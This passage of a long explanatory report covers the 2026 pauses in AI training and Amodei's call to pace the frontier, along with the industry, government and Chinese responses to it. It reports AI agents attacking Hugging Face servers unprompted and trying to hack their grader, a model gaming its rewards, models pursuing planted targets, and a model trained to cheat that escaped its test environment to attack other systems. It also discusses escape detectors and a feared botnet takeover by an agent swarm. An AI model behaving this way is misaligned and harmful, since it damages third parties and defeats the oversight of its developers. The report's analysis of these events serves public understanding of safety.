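OpenAI also reported an improvement in the models. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the result suggests that the model itself behaves better in one known situation, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in new ones.

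Anthropic was slower to disclose its pause. On 19 August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Most of this training had resumed by then, so the pause was probably under way when Anthropic made its 19 August claim.

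Anthropic's pause covered only higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. The company also suspended outsiders' cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly suspended its own. It built a detector that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, and it adapted the detector for training. Some environments remained closed at the end of August, pending manual review or a better detector. Anthropic blamed its incidents on poor operational security as well as the models' reasoning and recklessness.

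An experiment supported the decision to concentrate on training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. Several public Claude models misbehaved less, as did the same model before this training. Anthropic did not think cheating explained every such failure, but the result is a good reason to repair faulty environments before training on them.

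| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 18 August | 31 August |
| Main pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| Response to a serious alert | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes | The detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
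| Stated cause | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Incidents involving Claude models |

### Did the statement cause the pauses?

Some people in the industry credited the staff statement for the pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. Roon added that next time companies should slow down before they lose control of their models.

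The timing does not fit that explanation well. On 28 July, the day the statement appeared, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had already forced OpenAI to pause model training. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced strict controls that would slow its research. OpenAI did not give exact dates for its two-week pause, so Altman may have meant a different or narrower pause, but the company was slowing some work before the statement was public.

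The two companies also paused the kinds of work in which models had misbehaved or learned to cheat. They did not stop automated AI research in general, which was the statement's main concern. The statement had called on the government to develop tools, not on companies to stop training.

Anthropic had taken similar steps before the summer without a public petition. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and other work.

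The incidents therefore better explain why the pauses began. The statement may still have had some influence, because several of its signatories helped run the companies' research and could have argued for longer pauses or more disclosure. It probably also affected the companies' language. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its August announcement, and Anthropic distinguished pacing within one company from pacing across the field.

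By that distinction, both pauses were of the first kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies should use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

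His criticism is hard to dispute. Neither company had said in advance that it would pause for a set period after such a breakout, and each decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic disclosed its pause only after restarting most of the work. A competitor that wanted to slow down in return would have learned of the pause too late and could not have checked that it was real.

Anthropic had promised METR much wider access for its review than OpenAI had given. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees could also share confidential information with the reviewers. This access could give outsiders a better account of what had gone wrong at Anthropic, but checking whether a company had slowed down would require access during the slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei used the OpenAI incident to argue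 for pacing AI development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

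## 12 September 2026: Amodei's case for pacing and the endorsements by rivals

In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. On Saturday 12 September, four days after one of Anthropic's researchers resigned in protest, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies had to slow down. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had publicly agreed with him.

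### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. On 8 September he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", meaning by superintelligence AI that surpasses human abilities. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

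The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, a charge sceptics often make when AI companies talk about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which also quotes Amodei: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

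Coxon had worked at both companies, and the support of colleagues who stayed, and had more to lose, made him harder to dismiss. But his resignation probably increased the essay's audience more than it influenced the content. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the essay as not necessarily a direct response to Coxon, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks.

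### From faster progress to a captured internet

Amodei began with the downside of a slowdown. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic had tried a middle way, building AI carefully and encouraging rivals to compete on safety. Over the previous few months he had decided this was not enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

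His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. The figures Anthropic published in June support part of this, but they stop in May. Readers had to rely on the companies' own accounts for evidence of any further jump since then.

His second reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software grading them. The outside investigation in August supports the main points of this description, though it found that some agents refused to take part.

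He then argued that a swarm with the same degree of misalignment but greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is run by one controller and hard to remove. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is also the threshold that OpenAI's current framework and Anthropic's first policy set for the worst kind of harm.

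This forecast assumes that capabilities will grow fast enough. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it would be 2.8 times as long after six months and 8 times as long after twelve. But nobody knows how difficult it would be to take over the internet. In July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, which is far short of controlling most of the world's computers. Still, the flaws Mythos had found by April suggest that there would have been openings for a much larger attack.

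The forecast also assumes that misalignment will stay about as bad. Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests gave some reason to doubt this, but developers can train a known failure out of a model and still miss the next one. Amodei presented the takeover as a worry about what a swarm could do, and it is best read that way. His window runs from March to September 2027, so nobody could check the forecast in early December.

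He also rejected the view that the attack was one company's failure. Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if it had been responsible for OpenAI's incident.

### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei thought supporters of a pause in 2023 had no good answer to this question. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

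In Anthropic's experiment with faulty training environments, for example, a model learned to cheat and then attacked other systems for a better score. Researchers could not have observed this in 2023 because no model was capable of the attack.

Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that companies used the time to advance alignment. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. The size of the benefit is his own judgement, since nobody can yet say how much a year of research would improve safety. The need for alignment research also explains why he preferred pacing to a pause. Pacing would keep giving researchers newer models to study, and the dangers he cared about most were appearing in the newest ones.

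### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order. Anthropic bound itself only to the first.

In that step, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators, from outside groups such as METR, would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Checking the training process matters because most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

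Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he also wanted companies to work with government to formalize the role of permanent evaluators.

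Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR would be at Anthropic by invitation. The duties he listed also do not include stopping a training run, so Anthropic could let outsiders watch it, as it had promised, without slowing down.

Even so, better monitoring would make a later agreement easier to keep, because cheating would be riskier. An evaluator with an employee's access is far more likely to notice a secret training run than a competitor reading public reports. How much this helps the competitor depends on what the evaluator is allowed to tell outsiders.

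In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that the law made some forms of coordination difficult, so he wanted an American antitrust waiver, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Development would slow in this step, but his outline named no speed, and Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

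Berkowitz reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called the same day for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow the most advanced ones to be blocked if they proved unsafe. Amodei had proposed much the same in June.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei acknowledged, as he had at Davos, that verifying compliance would be hard.

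### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei wrote that, without the third step, American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, would limit how much democracies could slow down (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If democracies slowed by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would "pull ahead", with serious risks to national security. Anthropic's February policy had applied similar reasoning to competing companies.

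Suppose that American companies lead Chinese developers by eight months' worth of progress at normal speed. If the American companies slow to half speed for a year while the Chinese developers continue as before, the Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese make twelve. The Americans gain six months for safety work, and their lead shrinks from eight months to two.

The table shows what happens if they follow this plan but have misjudged their lead.

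| True lead at the start | Slowing that would keep a two-month reserve | Position after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | 4 months | Level |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | None | 4 months behind |

If the true lead is four months, half the Americans' estimate, the safe amount of slowing falls by two-thirds, from six months to two, because the reserve stays at two months. With the Americans working at half speed, Chinese developers would catch up after eight months, four months before the plan ends.

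Such mistakes are likely because a lead is hard to define. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead refers to, how large it is and how long it lasts. American companies might be eight months ahead in programming but only two in cyberattacks, in which case the table would produce two results. Comparing public models isn't enough, because developers in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones. If thieves stole the weights of the best American model, much of the lead would disappear at once.

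But if a follower slows down as it has fewer of the leader's ideas left to learn, as in Gan's model, the example understates how long the Americans could go slowly.

Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If these measures slowed Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed, the lead in the example would shrink by three months a year instead of six. American companies could then work at half speed for two years and gain a year for safety work.

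That would barely provide the "year or two" Amodei hoped for. With an eight-month lead and no new controls, pacing among democracies would provide less time than that. Chip controls are therefore an important part of his plan, though they may complicate the third step.

### Nine hours of endorsements

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Berkowitz gives the times of the three replies.

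| Leader | Time | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12:30 p.m. | The need "to pace the frontier" | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | The essay's direction | Nothing specific |

Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's more recent joint calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 pause letter. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he added that AGI was a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. He did not say whether his own company, formerly xAI, would slow down or let evaluators in. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with it, although a slower Anthropic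 might rent less computing power.

Altman went furthest. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", in a message quoted by the blogger Manton Reece in a post with the same title as the staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman promised more details soon, but did not say who the evaluators would be, when they would start or how much OpenAI would slow down.

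Hassabis, who by then chaired DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". In January he had already favoured a joint pause. His September statement endorsed the essay's direction but did not commit Google to any of the three steps.

None of the three endorsements named a speed, a date or a training run to delay. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. The proposals, however, depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. A company risks little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, and it can sincerely believe this while still racing its rivals.

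The agreement could still have been useful. When the outcome depends on what rivals expect of each other, as it sometimes does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, public statements could make pacing look more realistic to all of them. But the companies would also need to see each other's progress, which would require something like the evaluators. Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way.

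### OpenAI delays its stock offering

On 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety", Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could work together. Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that the offering would not take place until 2027.

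Altman argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders. He told Shontell that he would have no problem defying investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. Defying investors should be easier for a company without public shareholders, who might sell their stock or sue if it halted a profitable product. But OpenAI's private investors also expected a return, and nobody had yet seen Altman defy them over a long pause.

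Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. As Ma noted, The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The company was then closely watching the offering by SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which raised $85 billion. SpaceX's shares rose at first and then fell sharply, and markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI may therefore have given up less by waiting than Altman implied. Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, was still preparing to go public.

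The delay left OpenAI free to keep training at full speed. Altman addressed pacing more directly when he said the company had discussed pausing as it reached new levels of capability, so that safety and alignment work could progress. He also hinted that the leading companies might soon announce a joint safety plan, which would require them to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

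## How governments, competitors and critics answered the September call

By Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump had played down the calls to slow AI development, a Chinese government spokesman had warned against fearmongering, and AI stocks had plunged. Some critics thought any slowdown was dangerous, while others thought the companies were asking for far too little.

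### Losing the lead to China

Trump told reporters on Sunday that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken the same position before the essay appeared. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

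The argument is most persuasive if AI soon speeds up its own development. A small lead could then grow quickly, and a country that had slowed down at the wrong moment, for a safety benefit that nobody can yet measure, might never catch up.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he limited the proposed slowdown among democracies to what their lead allowed. He also expected chip controls to widen that lead over the next three to five years. His dispute with Trump and Bessent is about whether to give up any of the lead for safety, and saying that the lead is valuable doesn't settle that question. Altman was blunter, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

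The size of the American lead over China matters here, and accounts of it conflict. Bessent called China "substantially behind" but still advanced, according to Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent says they will be discussing AI guardrails*. Castillo and Chan wrote that Chinese models were often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. The Next Web reported that shortly before the essay, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a system that some said rivalled those of the best American laboratories. In early December the best Chinese open-weight models still trailed the strongest American ones by some months. A lead of that size would allow a short slowdown, but probably not the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If Bessent is right that China is substantially behind, the United States could slow down for longer than his warnings suggest.

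Some of China's progress may also depend on America's. In the week before the essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies used the technique. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI to the country's self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

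If the agencies are right, slower American progress would also slow the Chinese developers who copy it, as in Li Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader. Blocking distillation could then lengthen the American lead without an agreement with China. Bessent instead told Congress that the United States needed more American open-source models to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). However, Chinese developers could also download those models.

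*Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article with the same title as the staff statement, quotes John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, who thought the companies' sincerity hardly mattered. He said restrictions on single companies or countries would struggle to hold because both powers were determined to keep moving. He compared the moment to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough for rivals to discuss limits. His comparison supports Amodei's third step, coordination with China, more than it supports racing.

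### The answer from Beijing

China's foreign ministry responded fairly mildly. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) carried his remarks. He neither offered to slow Chinese development nor ruled it out.

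The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which said the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). TechRadar attributed the phrase to Beijing, which made the ministry sound more hostile than it had been. The commerce ministry did use stronger language, though, calling the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan.

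The Beijing Daily commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", 2026) made a similar charge. It said the essay looked like a call to end "involution", a popular Chinese term for exhausting and self-defeating competition, but had exposed what some people in American technology really wanted.

Chinese critics offered a serious argument as well as insults. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen America's lead (Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research body, raised the same problem. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power,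 she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei might answer that democracies should first secure their lead and then negotiate from strength. But he was asking China to accept a slowdown that would leave it behind, perhaps for good, at what he called the geopolitically most important time. China would need some benefit in return, such as protection from dangerous American models or an eventual easing of the chip controls. His outline did not include any easing of the controls.

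Two weeks before the essay was published, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that before any talks the United States must prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). Embedded evaluators and compulsory testing could help provide that proof, so Amodei's first step might help the third, even though his chip policy made the third harder. In China, too, the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

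Distrust of Anthropic was stronger among Chinese engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post on 13 September that went viral. Liu expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, but he kept working on it because rivals would build the same thing if he stopped. He also thought that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies, and that the best protection was to make powerful models open and cheap.

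Liu has the same reason for continuing as the American companies, so he might in principle welcome an agreement that bound everyone, but his distrust would make him unlikely to accept one led by Anthropic. Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, though commenters on a DeepSeek engineer's blog are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. DeepSeek did not endorse the post.

Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts misread Amodei because they look for a commercial or anti-Chinese motive and miss how sincerely he believes in AI risk and liberal democracy. If so, further essays are unlikely to persuade them, but visible sacrifices by American companies would be harder to dismiss.

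### Protecting incumbents or advertising the product

Suspicion of commercial motives was just as common in America. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and podcast host, wrote that Amodei was making the case to end open source and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. The Atlantic noted that sceptics saw the warning that the companies' products were getting too powerful as a form of advertising.

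Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business of selling access to closed ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the paper that a company seen as "strategic infrastructure" gains political importance, higher barriers against competitors and a higher valuation.

Regulation can produce such barriers even if nobody intends it to. If testing a model costs $50 million, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends half. Amodei's June proposal would reduce this problem by covering only models above a computing-power threshold, but a growing rival would eventually exceed that threshold. Developers of open models would face a further problem, because a regulator might reasonably ask how they could prevent users from removing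 the safeguards.

The charge that the call was marketing has weaker support. AI stocks plunged on the first trading day after the essay, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the call would have been a risky way to advertise. But the lasting financial damage appears to have been small. In November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). As with the similar suspicions in June, Amodei's motives can't be inferred from the share price, and a commercial motive wouldn't make the danger any smaller.

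David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, wrote that because the companies were the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to. He told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, and for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reported the exchange in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and Bolt (2026) presented it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* as a challenge the companies could not meet.

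Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* also noted that, four days after the essay, none of the companies had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed because of pacing.

Sacks was partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training in August without anyone's permission, and Anthropic had just promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Either company could also have announced a delay. But if only those two slowed down, they would still have to worry about Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. An agreement among all the American companies would solve part of that problem, but antitrust law might forbid it. Within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers had sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow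 down.

### The split inside the industry

The biggest companies did not all want a slowdown, though one would expect them to if it simply protected them. Huamani (2026) set out their positions for the Associated Press on 16 September in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Company | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing, with outside evaluators, government coordination and eventual cooperation with China |
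| OpenAI | In favour, and willing to work with rivals with or without government support |
| xAI | Musk in favour; had suggested in the summer that competitors test each other's models |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis in favour of the direction; wanted an industry-funded standards body |
| Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but opposed control by a few companies |
| Meta | Against coordination; each company should ensure its own safety |
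| Nvidia | Against a slowdown and against new laws |

Microsoft is a major cloud company that also develops its own models. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, shared the aim of safe development but had a separate complaint against Anthropic. He thought treating Claude like a person made AI more dangerous.

Smaller laboratories had given the general idea some support in July, when Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the staff statement. The signatories requested only tools to make pacing possible. Among open-model developers, DeepSeek's Liu was a prominent opponent of American control, but he spoke for himself.

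OpenAI's support had limits. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. That is a much smaller change than a halt. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had promised to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

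The opponents trusted existing incentives to keep AI development safe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that every laboratory already faces "significant liability" and can move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the market forces are already there". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang had told AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Both men also have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells the chips that faster training requires. Meta was not one of the "four biggest AI labs" that Berkowitz counted as endorsing a slower pace, and a company trying to catch up has little reason to help preserve the current ranking.

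Liability encourages caution, but it works poorly for very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on removing the risk, even though spending up to $5 billion would benefit society. The gap is smaller for richer companies and larger for start-ups.

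Liability also requires someone to know who caused the harm. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The prospect of being sued did not prevent the attack, and reportedly did not persuade OpenAI's executives to slow their testing when employees raised concerns.

European law relies partly on liability, the remedy Sacks prefers. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a producer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers before anything goes wrong. Policymakers in Europe and elsewhere had no common answer to the September call. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described mixed reactions and governments struggling to agree on how to balance safety with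 innovation.

### Who should set the pace

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to leaving the effort to "a handful of entities" and wanted many countries, companies and academic fields to have a say. Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing tech executives' manifestos, developed the objection most fully in Tech Policy Press.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is probably sincere. But he argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which in his view is winning the race, and that Anthropic will revise any proposal that gets in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone going public. Karpf's prediction has some support, because Anthropic foresaw that keeping its promise to stop alone would hurt the company and withdrew the promise in February.

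Karpf argues more specifically that embedded evaluators would lack what makes bank supervisors useful: the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has neither advantage. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 would be tempted to apply. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators salaries close to Anthropic's, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

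Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Sacks doubted METR's independence too, although he wanted less regulation and Karpf wanted more.

OpenAI's handling of the outside investigation into the July attack supports this criticism. The company limited what the investigators could examine, and a regulator with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

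However, Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in June he proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Karpf's better point is that the companies should not write the law. Fran Bennett made a similar objection in 2024, when the Seoul signatories kept the power to choose their own thresholds.

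As an alternative, Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who argues that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices could help punish a company that misrepresents its safety measures, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how fast the whole field should move.

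Other executives proposed different judges. Hassabis's standards body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and the industry would probably have to fund it to attract good staff. Industry funding could solve the salary problem but would leave some of the dependence that worries Karpf. Musk doubted that government officials understood the technology well enough, and suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, so someone else would need to make the final decision.

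### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Liu Shaoshan argued that technology companies have strong incentives to exaggerate how powerful, mysterious and dangerous their products are, but he said that long-term risks deserved serious attention.

There are good reasons for doubt. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months goes far beyond anything that has happened. Better isolation might have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since reported better behaviour from a newer model. Predictions of human extinction by 2030 have even less direct evidence.

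Anthropic found incidents of its own similar to the attack. These cases are good evidence that current models can cause serious harm while carrying out an assigned task, and that companies sometimes notice late. They do not show that a more capable swarm would defeat the defences of 2027. A person could reasonably accept the case for outside evaluators, which can rest on past incidents, and still doubt the case for slowing the whole field, which depends more on the forecasts.

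In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Axios that the laboratories must take responsibility for their risks and that alarmism without solutions was not leadership (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He also said that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he accepted the value of safe development and closer cooperation between the two countries. A warning system could help each country respond to a runaway agent or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't require either to build AI more slowly, so it fits his belief that America must stay ahead.

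### The case for a halt

Other critics thought that slowing development, as Amodei proposed, was far too weak a response to the danger he described. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and called for an international ban. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%.

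Pacing also means choosing a speed before anyone knows how much time safety research needs. Suppose that developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in one year at the normal rate of progress. At half speed, they would reach it in two years. If safety research needs three years, that is a year too early, and they would have to slow to a third of the normal speed instead. Since nobody knows whether the research needs two years or ten, advocates of a halt would rather make further progress depend on proof of safety than on a date.

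Amodei replies that researchers learn about alignment from newer models, so a halt would also slow safety work. He has a point, but he also says existing models already offer researchers an almost endless supply of insight. His more practical objection is that a halt, like any long slowdown, would need other countries to take part.

Some politicians wanted to try anyway. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would:

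- outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits;
- pause advanced AI development;
- create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

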